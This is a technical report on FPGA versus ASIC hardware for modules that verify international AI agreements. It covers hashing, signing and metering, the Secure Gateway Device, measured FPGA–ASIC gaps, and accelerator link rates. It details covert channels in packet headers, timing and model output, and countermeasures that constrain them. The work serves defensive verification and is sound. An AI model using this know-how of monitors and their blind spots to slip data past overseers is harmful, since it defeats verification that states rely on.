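# FPGA versus ASIC for AI verification hardware: speed, area, power and cost of attestation functions

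## What an FPGA verification module is and what it has to do

A verification module is a hardware device that monitors the traffic or activity of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and produces records that an outside party can check. Researchers have proposed such modules for agreements between states on AI development, where each side may accept limits only if it can confirm that the other keeps to them. The literature calls the two parties the Prover, which runs the data center and has to show compliance, and the Verifier, which checks it. Under a treaty between two AI powers, each state would be Prover at home and Verifier abroad, so both have reason to want a module that the Prover cannot fool and the Verifier cannot use for espionage.

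In principle, the accelerators could do this job themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies severe security problems with that approach. The same chip would run the workload and attest to it, and a design flaw discovered later could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Engineers can design a separate device for security alone, and operators could retrofit some kinds to existing accelerators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a close relative, the flexHEG, as a guarantee processor on the same device as the AI chip. Whoever builds a separate module has to choose between a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which engineers configure after manufacture by loading its logic circuit as a file, and an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), whose circuit is fixed at the factory.

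### Two ways to build the same circuit

An FPGA builds its logic from look-up tables, or LUTs. A LUT is a tiny memory in which the input signals form an address and the output is the bit stored there. *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (Kastner, Matai and Neuendorffer, 2018) explains this with a two-input LUT, which has four memory cells, one for each combination of inputs. With 0, 0, 0, 1 in the cells, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the LUT acts as an AND gate. Changing the contents to 0, 1, 1, 0 makes it an exclusive-OR gate without altering the hardware. A LUT with K inputs needs 2<sup>K</sup> cells. Most FPGAs use LUTs with four to six inputs, which need 16 to 64 cells each, and the larger chips have millions of LUTs.

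Flip-flops sit next to the LUTs, and each holds one bit from one clock tick to the next so a circuit can work in stages. A grid of ready-made wires with programmable switches at the crossings runs between these small groups of logic. The wiring takes up most of the chip's programmable area, and the longest path a signal has to travel limits the clock speed.

Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware description language, and software translates it into a configuration file called a bitstream. For a large device, this file can exceed a billion bits. At power-up, a controller on the FPGA copies the bitstream, usually from flash memory on the same board, into the FPGA's configuration cells. These cells set every LUT and switch, so loading a different bitstream produces a different circuit.

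Modern FPGAs also contain hard blocks, which are fixed circuits for common jobs such as multiplication and data storage. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) aptly likens them to small ASICs embedded in the chip. A hard block is faster and smaller than the same function in LUTs, but it does only what it was designed to do. The important hard blocks for a module on a network link are the ones *Bridging the Gap* (2020) lists for external communication. These are high-speed transceivers, which turn the signal on the link into bits, and ready-made controllers for Ethernet and for PCIe, the standard connection to a host computer.

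An ASIC has none of this apparatus. Its gates are transistors in fixed positions, connected directly by metal wires, and no area goes to configuration cells or unused switches. But an ASIC first has to go through physical design, layout, fabrication and verification, whereas a team can put a complete system on an off-the-shelf FPGA in weeks, according to Boutros and Betz (2023), in *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture*. The FPGA's owner can also fix a fault in the field by loading a new bitstream. That would suit a treaty whose technical annex is likely to change, though the parties would have to agree on who may load the bitstream and how each confirms which one is running.

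### Why distrustful parties might want an FPGA

The main political argument for the FPGA is that nobody can easily inspect a finished chip. In *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem* (bunniestudios), the hardware engineer Andrew Huang notes that a software user can instantly confirm that a program matches the version experts reviewed, while the owner of a modern chip would have to destroy it layer by layer or borrow a building-sized microscope. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed countermeasures to sabotage during design and manufacture and found none sufficient by itself. An FPGA leaves the factory without the sensitive circuit, so a saboteur would have to guess where a hashing circuit will later sit, and the user can randomise the placement with every build. Huang thinks a broadly effective attack would enlarge the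 chip enough to show up on an X-ray. However, FPGAs are less efficient than ASICs. In a 2007 measurement cited by Boutros and Betz, circuits built only from lookup tables (LUTs) took up 35 times the area of their ASIC equivalents on average and ran four times slower.

The argument has limits. Somebody still designs and manufactures the blank FPGA, and usually supplies the software that produces the bitstream. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) places vulnerabilities in both the blank device and the application. The hard blocks and the input and output pins stay where the maker put them, so an attacker knows in advance where the network data will enter. Huang himself calls random placement cheap and useful but not bulletproof. Buyers also have few suppliers to choose from, which the Atlantic Council's *Securing Silicon Pathway* (2025) counts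 as a risk to availability. An FPGA makes targeted sabotage harder, but a state that distrusts every FPGA vendor gains much less from it.

### The four attestation functions

Whichever chip it uses, the module has up to four jobs, which go by the name of attestation functions.

Hashing commits the Prover to data without revealing it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits, and changing one character of the file produces a very different string. Suppose the data center sends a customer an answer in March, and the module passes only the answer's hash to the Verifier. In June, the Verifier asks for the data behind that hash. The Prover has to hand the original answer to a secure checking facility, because an edited version would have a different hash.

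Signing binds a record to a device. The module holds a secret key and uses it to sign, for example, the day's list of hashes. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this module signed this list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss the same principle for chips that prove their location, and warn that anyone who extracts the key can impersonate the chip.

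Scher and Thiergart consider a rule under which 128 chips may exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The connection could carry text answers but not the traffic of a large distributed training run. Metering would mean counting the bytes per second on that connection to check whether the limit holds.

A workload check tests whether the job the Prover declared is the job that ran. For a declared training run, the Verifier can pick a random segment, have trusted machines repeat it, and compare the results. Because other machines repeat the work, the module mostly has to supply evidence that the Prover could not have altered. The Verifier can spot-check records instead of checking them all. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. If one record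 in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges catch at least one about 96% of the time, however many records there are.

The four jobs place very different loads on the hardware. Hashing must process every byte that crosses the link, but one signature can cover a whole batch of hashes, and a basic meter needs little more than a counter.

### One packet through the Secure Gateway Device

The most concrete design so far is the Secure Gateway Device, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). It handles north-south traffic, meaning everything that passes between the data center and the outside world, and is meant to stop the Prover from secretly sending out the results of an undeclared workload. In the paper's illustrated layout, the device sits just inside the point where the data center removes the encryption used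 on the public internet, so it handles readable data. If the internal links are also encrypted, the device hashes the encrypted data and the Prover keeps the keys for later checks.

An outgoing packet with part of a chatbot's answer consists of a payload, which is the text itself, and headers, which specify where the network should deliver it. The sender can fill some header fields more or less freely, and a dishonest sender can hide messages in them. For example, when a server in the data center opens a connection, it picks a port number, typically from a range of about 28,000, and this choice alone can carry almost 15 bits. The first stage of the device, called an Active Warden, therefore overwrites such fields with random values and sets padding to zero. It also has to keep a table of the original values, at around 200 bytes per connection, because replies could not be delivered without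 it.

Either party could abuse those random values if it chose them alone, so the two sides produce them jointly with a coin-flip protocol. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit. The two sides do this in bulk beforehand and use the results in strict order, so generating the values doesn't delay the packet.

The device next re-times the packets, because the gaps between them can also carry a message. It holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, with a buffer window of 10 milliseconds on a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), the number of packets in each window could still encode about 19 bits, and the order in which packets from different connections leave could encode far more. They propose sending a fixed number of packets per connection and prescribing the order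 of connections. The buffer would probably need separate memory chips, because ten milliseconds of traffic at that speed comes to 125 megabytes, while Kastner and colleagues put the block memory of an FPGA in the range of megabytes.

The payload then goes to the hash processor, which computes one hash over an agreed number of packets. In the paper's example, one hash covers 150 packets, each containing one token (a word or piece of a word) of output. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the Prover has to record that split. Larger groups save storage, but the Verifier must have more work repeated for each challenge. Very small groups risk revealing the Prover's output. With one token per hash and a predictable format, the Verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary and see which hash matches.

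While the packet continues to the customer, its group's hash travels to the Verifier over a dedicated fibre. On the way, the hash passes through a second re-timing stage, which the Prover controls, because a rigged hash processor could otherwise signal to the Verifier through the timing of its output.

Each processor in this chain in effect belongs to one party, and the other party does not trust it, so passive optical splitters are used to let the parties check the traffic. A splitter is a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre into two copies, and it has no logic or software in which to hide a function. One splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives, so the Prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Another lets the Verifier's side check that the Prover's re-timer has not altered the hashes. Optical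 isolators, which pass light in one direction only, keep the Prover from interfering with the Verifier's branch. Both parties can also watch the Warden's output and confirm that it used the agreed random values.

This arrangement somewhat weakens the case for FPGAs, since the design does not depend on a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues still favour them because they are adaptable and an attacker in the supply chain cannot anticipate the circuit. Such an attack remains a concern because the Verifier still relies on its own hash processor, and may have bought the chip from a factory it does not control.

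The Secure Gateway Device is a design that has not yet been validated in hardware. The team's Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, some 2,500 times slower than a single 100 Gb/s link. The individual parts have better precedents, since other researchers have built Active Wardens for 100 Gb/s and stock exchanges use FPGA taps to record trading. Nobody has yet shown the parts working together against a determined opponent. The device also does not close every channel. The design assumes that no other path leads out of the building, and a Prover could still hide information in the wording of the model's answers. The paper's worst-case estimate is that a very large cluster could leak up to about 40 megabits per second this way.

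### The sizing question

For an engineer the first thing to settle is whether the module can keep up, and the calculation is short. A core is one copy of the circuit for a function, and several can work side by side:

number of cores = required rate ÷ rate per core, rounded up

A core's rate is the average number of bits it accepts per clock cycle times the clock frequency. If each core handles 30 Gb/s, for example, a 100 Gb/s link needs four cores. A core built in stages can accept new data before it has finished with the old, so its rate alone does not determine how long a packet spends inside. Adding cores raises the total rate but does not shorten that delay.

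Area, power and price depend on the number of cores. Multiplying the number of cores by the LUTs per core gives the area, which determines how large an FPGA the module needs. The power the cores add to the chip's idle draw depends largely on the amount of active logic and its clock frequency. An FPGA needs more silicon than an ASIC to handle the same traffic because its slower clock requires more cores and each core takes more silicon, so the two penalties multiply. An FPGA costs roughly the same per unit from the first module on, while an ASIC has a large one-time design cost that is small per unit only in a long production run.

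Cankaya and colleagues roughly estimate that twelve hashing cores would use about 13% of the LUTs in a commercial FPGA. The estimate covers only hashing, not the Warden, the connection tables or the re-timing buffers.

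## The measured gap between FPGAs and ASICs

The factor of 35 in area comes from an experiment at the University of Toronto. In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon and Rose (2007) built a collection of circuit designs both on a commercial FPGA and as standard-cell ASICs, the usual kind, which software assembles from a library of ready-drawn gates. The gap is the ratio between the two versions, so a gap of 35 in area means that the FPGA uses 35 square millimetres of silicon for what the ASIC fits into one.

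Earlier estimates of the area gap ranged from about 7 to 88 times. Kuon and Rose reviewed them and found a weakness in each. A 1992 textbook by Brown and colleagues put the gap at 8 to 12 times in area and about 3 times in speed, but it relied on advertised gate counts and anecdotal clock speeds, and it compared FPGAs with an older, less dense kind of chip than standard cells. In 2002, Zuchowski and colleagues found that a single LUT was 12 to 14 times slower than a single gate and used over 500 times the power, but one LUT can do the work of several gates, so these figures exaggerate the difference for a whole circuit. Wilton and colleagues found an area gap of 88 times for one small module. Compton and Hauck found an average of only 7.2 times over many circuits, which they attributed to the hard blocks in their FPGA.

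### How Kuon and Rose compared the two

Both versions used 90 nm technology. TSMC made the FPGA, Altera's Stratix II, and the gate library for the ASICs came from STMicroelectronics. The two processes differ in detail, but Kuon and Rose judged them close enough to compare. All the results come from software analysis of finished layouts, so nobody had to manufacture the ASICs.

The designs came from a public library, OpenCores, and from projects at the university. They included digital filters, small processors, ciphers and network circuits. FPGAs and ASICs use different design software, which can turn the same source code into rather different circuits. Kuon and Rose therefore counted the flip-flops in both versions and threw out any design where the counts differed by more than 5%.

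To measure the FPGA area, they counted the blocks of each type that a design used and multiplied each count by the silicon area of that type of block, including the wiring around it. Altera supplied the block areas in confidence, so the published results are all ratios. For the ASIC, they used the area of the finished core, including its memories. They excluded the input and output pads from both areas.

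This method favours the FPGA in two ways. FPGAs come in a few fixed sizes, and a buyer pays for the whole chip even if the design fills half of it, whereas Kuon and Rose counted only the area of the blocks each design used. They also ignored the fixed mix of logic, memory and multipliers on a real device. On the other hand, they counted a partly used block in full. Counting only the used part of each logic block lowered the average gap for circuits without hard blocks from 35 to 32.

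Kuon and Rose compared speed using the delay along the longest signal path in each circuit, under worst-case operating conditions. FPGA placement software starts from a random seed and its results vary slightly, so they ran it five times per design and kept the fastest result. FPGA makers also test their finished chips and sell them in speed grades. ASIC makers generally don't, so their customers have to plan for the slowest chip that leaves the factory. Kuon and Rose reported comparisons with both the fastest FPGA grade, which shows what a buyer can get, and the slowest, which is fairer to the ASIC.

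A circuit uses dynamic power when its signals switch, and static power, through leakage, even when they don't. Kuon and Rose ran the FPGA and ASIC versions of each design at 33 MHz so that both did the same work in the same time. They simulated designs with realistic test data where they had it, but for most designs they had none and assumed that every wire switched equally often. Where they could try both methods, they saw no consistent bias between them.

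### Area, speed and dynamic power

The results depend on which hard blocks a circuit uses. Each number below is the average for the FPGA version divided by the average for the ASIC version.

| Hard blocks in use | Area | Delay, fastest grade | Delay, slowest grade | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 14 |
| Memories | 33 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 14 |
| Multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 12 |
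| Memories and multipliers | 18 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

The averages hide a wide spread. Among circuits without hard blocks, the area ratio ran from 17 to 54.

Hard blocks save a lot of area because they are already close to ASIC circuits, apart from the programmable connections around them. They do little for speed. A hard multiplier is fast, but its position on the chip is fixed, so signals may have to travel further to reach it. Two of the test circuits also multiplied very small numbers, for which hard multipliers offered no real gain, and one needed more multipliers than the chip had, so its longest path still ran through LUTs.

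Most of the circuits were small, which probably widened the measured gap. A large ASIC needs spare space and extra amplifiers for its long wires, while the FPGA already includes them. The FPGA's clock network also serves the whole chip, so it uses a disproportionate amount of power when the circuit is small. However, Kuon and Rose designed every ASIC in the power test for maximum speed. An ASIC designed only to match the FPGA's speed could use less power, which would make the power gap wider than they measured.

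Kuon and Rose's figures also leave out the circuits that drive a chip's inputs and outputs. Those are hard blocks in an FPGA, and they expected them to have a smaller power gap than the core. A verification module has fast network transceivers, so its overall power ratio may well be below 14.

Kuon and Rose got no usable ratio for static power. For circuits without hard blocks, the FPGA leaked 87 times as much as the ASIC for typical chips at 25 °C, and 5.4 times as much for worst-case chips at 85 °C. Designers care mostly about the worst case, but the ASIC library had worst-case data only for a higher temperature, so Kuon and Rose had to scale it down. Leakage also varies greatly between manufacturing processes, and the chips came from two foundries, so part of any difference could come from the foundries. Kuon and Rose did find that the static power and area ratios tend to rise together,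 with a correlation of about 0.8. Hard blocks therefore reduce leakage as well as area, but an engineer who needs a number in watts has to get it for the particular FPGA.

### Where the area and the time go

The main cause of the area gap is the programmable wiring. Kuon and Rose had earlier modeled another commercial FPGA, the Xilinx Virtex-E, and calculated that LUTs and flip-flops occupied 3.4% of the area of one logic tile. Programmable connections took up the rest. If an ASIC needs about as much area for the same logic as the LUTs and flip-flops do, and almost none for the connections, the gap should be at least 100 ÷ 3.4, or about 29. That is reasonably close to the measured 35, considering that it comes from a different chip and method.

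Programmable wiring also accounts for much of the delay. Darvishi (2025), in *Pipeline-Stage—Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations of a RISC-V Processor*, implemented the same small processor on an FPGA and as an ASIC and broke down the delay along the longest path. In the FPGA, routing made up 68% of the delay on average, which is why a faster multiplier helps an FPGA so little. In the ASIC, routing made up about 27%, and the logic itself took most of the time.

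The gap also depends on how the FPGA maker designs the chip. *Measuring and Navigating the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon, 2007) varied the architecture and transistor sizes of model FPGAs and found useful designs that differed by up to 2.1 times in delay and 2.0 times in area. LUT size made the most difference. The 2007 measurement that gave the ratio of 35 covered a single FPGA design, as *Navigating the Gap Using Architecture and Process Technology Scaling* (Kuon and Rose, 2010) acknowledged, so the ratio may not hold exactly for another vendor's chip.

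### The combined factor of 119, and the estimate of 4.7

For a module that has to meet a required rate, the area and delay penalties multiply. Suppose an ASIC core has area A and handles data at rate R. On the FPGA, the same core takes 35A and handles R ÷ 3.4. Matching the ASIC takes 3.4 such cores:

area at equal throughput = 3.4 × 35A = 119A

Kuon and Rose call 119 a minimum. It is based on the fastest speed grade, and with the slowest grade the product is 161. It also applies only if the work divides perfectly among the cores and no silicon is needed to distribute the data and collect the results. Real designs also need whole cores, so replacing one ASIC core takes four FPGA cores and 140 times the area. For circuits that use both memories and multipliers, the same multiplication gives 18 × 3.0, or 54.

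At the optimistic end is an area gap of 4.7, which Kuon and Rose estimated for a design that uses everything on a Stratix II. For this they assumed a gap of 35 for ordinary logic, 1 for the large memories and 2 for the other hard blocks. If these take up shares l, m and h of the FPGA's area, the overall gap is:

area gap = 1 ÷ (l/35 + m/1 + h/2)

The hard blocks dominate this sum because a square millimetre of them replaces far more ASIC area than a square millimetre of LUTs. The estimate therefore applies only to a design that needs memories, multipliers and logic in the proportions the manufacturer chose, and fills all of them. In the detailed tables that the pair had published a year before, the lowest area ratio was 9.8, more than twice the estimate of 4.7, for a digital filter with 50 small multipliers. The estimate also covers only area, and the FPGA would still be several times slower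 than the ASIC.

Silicon area matters mainly because it costs money, but extra area sometimes costs little. If a chip needs so many input and output pads that they determine its size, the logic can grow without making the chip bigger. For a small chip, the package can be a large part of the price. A 35-fold area gap therefore does not mean that the FPGA costs 35 times as much.

### Ciphers and network circuits

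*Measuring the Gap between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives the results for each circuit. Its 23 circuits include five ciphers but no hash function or signature circuit. The ciphers are the circuits in the set most similar to a hashing core, since both scramble data through many rounds of simple bit operations. DES is an old encryption standard and AES is its successor. In the table below, the descriptions are based on the circuits' file names, delay is for the fastest speed grade, and the last column is area multiplied by delay, as in the calculation of 119.

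| Circuit | LUTs | Memory bits | Area | Delay | Dynamic power | Area × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, small version | 595 | 0 | 43 | 1.8 | 26 | 77 |
| DES, fast version | 2,604 | 0 | 23 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 64 |
| AES, 192-bit key | 1,456 | 0 | 49 | 4.0 | 12 | 196 |
| AES encryption | 809 | 32,768 | 27 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 100 |
| AES decryption | 943 | 34,176 | 21 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 84 |

The combined penalty ranges from 64 to 196, so an estimate of 119 for an unmeasured cipher could be off by nearly a factor of two in either direction. Even within DES, the small version has almost twice the area ratio of the fast one but loses less speed.

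The AES circuits show how much a suitable hard block can narrow the gap between FPGAs and ASICs. AES repeatedly substitutes bytes using a fixed 256-entry table, and 32,768 bits is exactly enough for sixteen copies of that table. The encryption circuit presumably keeps them in the FPGA's hard memories. Its area ratio is 27 and its power ratio is 4.0, compared with 49 and 12 for the AES circuit without memories. The circuits also differ in other ways, so the memories may not explain the whole difference.

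The FPGA probably looks better here than it should on the two AES circuits with memories. For the 2006 version, Kuon and Rose could only get slow, low-power memories for their ASICs, which made the FPGA look faster. When they repeated the work with faster memories, the average delay ratio for circuits using memory rose from 2.3 to 3.5, and the average power ratio rose from 9.2 to 14. The averages for circuits without hard blocks changed much less, from 40 to 35 in area, 3.2 to 3.4 in delay and 12 to 14 in power, so the DES rows and the 192-bit AES row should still be roughly right. The DES power figures, however, rest on the assumption that every wire switches equally often.

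Two network circuits in the same tables are relevant to a module's packet handling. An Ethernet controller had an area ratio of 34 but a delay ratio of only 1.6. A much larger circuit named "atm", probably a switch for the ATM telecommunications standard, had an area ratio of 93, the highest of any circuit.

### Building blocks against custom chips

Full-custom chips are faster than standard-cell ASICs because engineers draw and tune the important circuits by hand, which takes far more effort. Wong, Betz and Rose (2014), in *Quantifying the Gap Between FPGA and Custom CMOS to Aid Microarchitectural Design*, compared a 65 nm Stratix III FPGA with published data for custom chips, first for whole processors and then for their component parts. They scaled the data for custom chips made at other nodes to 65 nm.

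Four commercial processors took 17 to 27 times as much area on an FPGA as on a custom chip. Three of them were also 18 to 26 times slower. The fourth, Intel's Nehalem, needed about as much logic as three large FPGAs contain. Engineers split it across five, which had to take turns communicating, so its clock speed gave no useful comparison. The slowdown of the other three is about what earlier work would predict. Wong and colleagues took the reported speed advantage of standard cells over FPGAs, 3.0 to 3.5 times, and multiplied it by that of custom chips over standard cells, 3 to 8 times, to get a range of 9 to 28.

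The area ratio for custom chips is lower than the 35 for standard cells, even though custom chips are more heavily optimized. Wong and colleagues think this is because designers of custom processors use extra area to gain speed. The study's ratios therefore apply to custom chips, and combining its area ratio with the delay ratio for standard cells gives a number that describes neither kind of chip.

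The results for individual parts are more useful to someone designing a module. Single-port hard memories took 2 to 5 times the area of custom ones, and multipliers and adders took about 4.5 to 7 times. Multiplexers, which select one of several signals, and content-addressable memories, which compare a search term with all their entries at once, both took over 100 times the area. If the "atm" circuit is indeed a switch, it probably contains many multiplexers, which may help explain its ratio of 93.

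A gateway has to look up the connection each packet belongs to, and an ASIC designer might well use a content-addressable memory for the connection table. Wong and colleagues found that a content-addressable memory built from an FPGA's LUTs and flip-flops took 100 to 210 times the area of a custom one. A version based on hard memories packed 2.4 times as many bits into the same area, but needed two clock cycles to store an entry.

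Ordinary memories can also have very high area ratios. A small memory with two read ports and one write port had a ratio of 2.8 when it used hard blocks. With four read ports and two write ports, the ratio was 12 for a clever arrangement of hard blocks and 179 for flip-flops and LUTs. Copying a circuit unchanged from an ASIC design can therefore make the FPGA look much worse than it needs to.

A longer pipeline suits an FPGA. It splits the circuit's work into more, shorter stages so that the clock can run faster. Most FPGA designs run out of LUTs before they run out of flip-flops, so the extra flip-flops that a longer pipeline needs are usually available. Wong and colleagues suggest that processor pipelines should be about 20% longer on an FPGA than in a custom chip. They did not compare power, because too little published data existed.

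### How unequal nodes distort a ratio

In Darvishi's test, a simple processor based on the open RISC-V instruction set averaged 493 MHz on a 20 nm FPGA and reached 1.85 GHz in a 7 nm ASIC. The ASIC was about 3.7 times faster, but part of that difference comes from its newer transistors, which an FPGA made at 7 nm would also have. The result therefore doesn't confirm the 2007 range of 3.4 to 4.6, even though it falls within it.

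The size of that part is hard to determine, but it can easily be large. When scaling between nodes, Wong and colleagues used a 23% cut in gate delay for the single step from 65 to 45 nm. A cut of that size would lower the ratio from 3.7 to less than 3, and 20 nm and 7 nm are more than one step apart. Later steps may have brought smaller gains, so the true ratio at equal nodes could fall within a fairly wide range.

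The ratio also depends on operating conditions. The ASIC reached 1.85 GHz under typical conditions but 1.63 GHz in the slowest case, which lowers the ratio to 3.3. The FPGA's speed varied by chance from 472 to 510 MHz across thirty runs of the placement software. The FPGA was also a radiation-tolerant model, which few module designers would choose.

The distortion would be worse for area. If each new node halves a circuit's area, as Wong and colleagues assumed, a true gap of 35 would appear as 280 when the ASIC is three generations ahead. The mismatch can also favour the FPGA. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, reported an area gap of 8.7 and a performance gap of 2.8 to 6.3 for neural-network circuits, but they compared a 20 nm FPGA with a 28 nm ASIC design. They estimated the FPGA's area by scaling down published figures for a 65 nm chip.

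No newer study seems to compare a broad set of circuits on an FPGA and in standard cells at the same node, so the 2007 figures are still the best available, and nobody knows how well they hold at 7 nm or below. Some older evidence suggests that the speed ratio is stable. Zuchowski and colleagues found that the delay of a LUT relative to a gate stayed about the same from 250 nm to 90 nm, although the density and power ratios varied.

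If the parties can buy a 7 nm FPGA but trust only an older factory to make their ASIC, they should compare those two chips directly, even though the manufacturing processes differ. They can use the result to decide which chip to buy, but they should not use it to estimate the overhead of programmability or to compare another pair of chips.

### Using the ratios to size a module

Which ratio to use depends mainly on whether the job can be split. Suppose an ASIC hashing core handles 40 Gb/s, a round number chosen for illustration. By the average ratio, the same core on a fast-grade FPGA would handle about 12 Gb/s, so a 100 Gb/s link would need three ASIC cores or nine FPGA cores. Each FPGA core takes 35 times the area of an ASIC core, so the FPGA design would take 105 times the area in total (315 units against 3). This is below the combined factor of 119 only because the third ASIC core is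 half idle. For work that can be split, an engineer should therefore start with the combined factor and then count whole cores.

Extra cores do not speed up a job that cannot be split. If the parties wanted one continuous hash over everything on the link, each step would need the result of the step before, so only the delay ratio would matter. The FPGA would stay at 9 to 12 Gb/s, depending on its speed grade, however much silicon the parties bought. They could avoid this limit by changing the protocol. The Secure Gateway Device, for example, computes a separate hash for each group of packets, so different cores can work on different groups.

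Dynamic power rises in proportion to clock frequency, so several slow cores use about as much as one fast core doing the same total work. The factor of 14 for dynamic power is already for equal work, so it should not also be multiplied by 3.4. Static power does increase with each added core, because every core leaks current.

Hard blocks change the area estimate a great deal but the delay estimate very little. It makes sense to check which parts of each function fit a hard memory, a multiplier or a transceiver, and to apply the area ratio of 35 only to what remains in LUTs. A connection table in hard memories might have a single-digit ratio, while the logic that rewrites packet headers could be well above the average because it selects among many fields. Once a team has a trial design, the design software's block count and timing report for the chosen chip should replace the averages.

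Second-hand figures should be checked against the original. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (Darvishi, 2025) gives the area gap from the 2007 study as 5 to 15. The study's averages were 35 without hard blocks and 18 with both kinds of hard block, and its only figure below 5 was an estimate for a fully used chip. An engineer using the 5 to 15 range for a circuit made only of LUTs would underestimate the area gap by a factor of between 2 and 7. Darvishi's paper also reports a test in which an ASIC ran 2.94 times faster than an FPGA, but the ASIC was built on a 7 nm process and the FPGA on a 20 nm process.

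## How much traffic the module must keep up with

The rate a module must handle depends mainly on where it taps the traffic. This rate varies far more between tap points than speed does between an FPGA and an ASIC. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators that answers customers in text might send out a few hundred gigabits per second in total. A single accelerator inside it can exchange data with its neighbours at more than thirty times that rate, and with its own memory at several hundred times that rate.

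An engineer needs two numbers for each position:

bits per second = number of links × line rate × directions watched

packets per second = bits per second ÷ bits per packet

The module must handle the line rate, which is the full speed of a link, because AI traffic comes in bursts. Sizing for the average would allow a smaller module, but it would fall behind during a burst. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) shows a training workload that fills its links completely for less than a millisecond at a time. If a module could process only half the line rate of a 1.6 Tb/s connection, a one-millisecond burst would leave 100 megabytes waiting. Like the re-timing buffer, this backlog would need separate memory chips, and without them the module would drop packets and leave gaps in the evidence.

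### Link rates of current accelerators

Manufacturers' bandwidth figures need converting before they can be compared. Network cards are usually rated in bits per second for one direction, while links between accelerators are rated in bytes per second for both directions combined. A reader who misses both differences can be wrong by a factor of 16. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gets the unit wrong, listing NVIDIA's newest network card at 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 1.6 terabits.

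The table below converts all rates to terabits per second (Tb/s). Network and link rates are for one direction. Memory rates cover reads and writes together, because both use the same wires.

| Accelerator | Network cards | Links to other accelerators | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1.6 | 12 | 154 |
| AMD MI455X | 2.4 | 14.4 | 186 |
| Google TPU 8t | 0.4 | 9.6 | 52 |
| Google Ironwood | 0.1 | 4.8 | 59 |

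The Rubin link and memory rates come from NVIDIA, and its network rate comes from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. AMD lists 600 GB/s of network bandwidth for the MI455X, counting both directions together, which agrees with the three 800 Gb/s cards that ServeTheHome describes. The Ironwood row comes from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. For the TPU 8t, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the memory rate, and ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* gives the link and network rates. ITPro's link rate of 19.2 Tb/s is exactly twice Ironwood's total for both directions, so the table uses half that figure.

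Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950DT would have 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 2 TB/s of link bandwidth. That is 32 Tb/s for memory and, if the link figure counts both directions, 8 Tb/s each way for the link. A module for Chinese accelerators would have to handle less traffic than one for Rubin, but the difference is too small to change the conclusions below.

NVIDIA reduced some of Rubin's bandwidths in autumn 2026 (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*). Memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and accelerator link bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, so older pages show higher values. The network total for a rack of 72 Rubins rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s, but probably no link became faster. Each tray of four Rubins also has an 800 Gb/s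 BlueField card, which WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists separately, and adding these cards to the others gives exactly the new total.

Network speed per accelerator is rising steeply between generations. According to StorageReview, the previous NVIDIA generation had an 800 Gb/s network card per accelerator, half of Rubin's rate. A module that only just keeps up with today's network cards may be too slow for the next accelerators an operator buys.

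### What a tap can see at each position

A tap at the north-south boundary captures every request, answer and file that enters or leaves the building, but not the computation inside. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed the Secure Gateway Device for this position, accept that it does not directly prevent a covert workload and only makes it hard to get the results out. If the results are small, or useful inside the building, the captured traffic may look normal.

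A tap at a server's network cards captures what servers send each other. In a large training run, this includes gradients, the corrections to the model that accelerators must combine after each step. The tap misses traffic on direct links between accelerators, and how many accelerators those links connect depends on the maker. NVIDIA's NVLink connects 72 Rubin accelerators in a rack, so a job that fits in one rack need not use the network cards at all, but a tap would capture traffic from any larger job. With 20.7 terabytes of accelerator memory, one rack can hold a very large model. Google directly links up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips, so a tap on its data center network could miss an entire training run on thousands of chips.

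Tapping the accelerator links closes that gap. A module there would capture the intermediate results that chips exchange when they split a model between them, but not the work a chip does alone. Baker and colleagues consider taps at this level very difficult. The links run at terabytes per second. NVLink is also proprietary, so an outside team would have to replace or modify it, possibly without its full specification.

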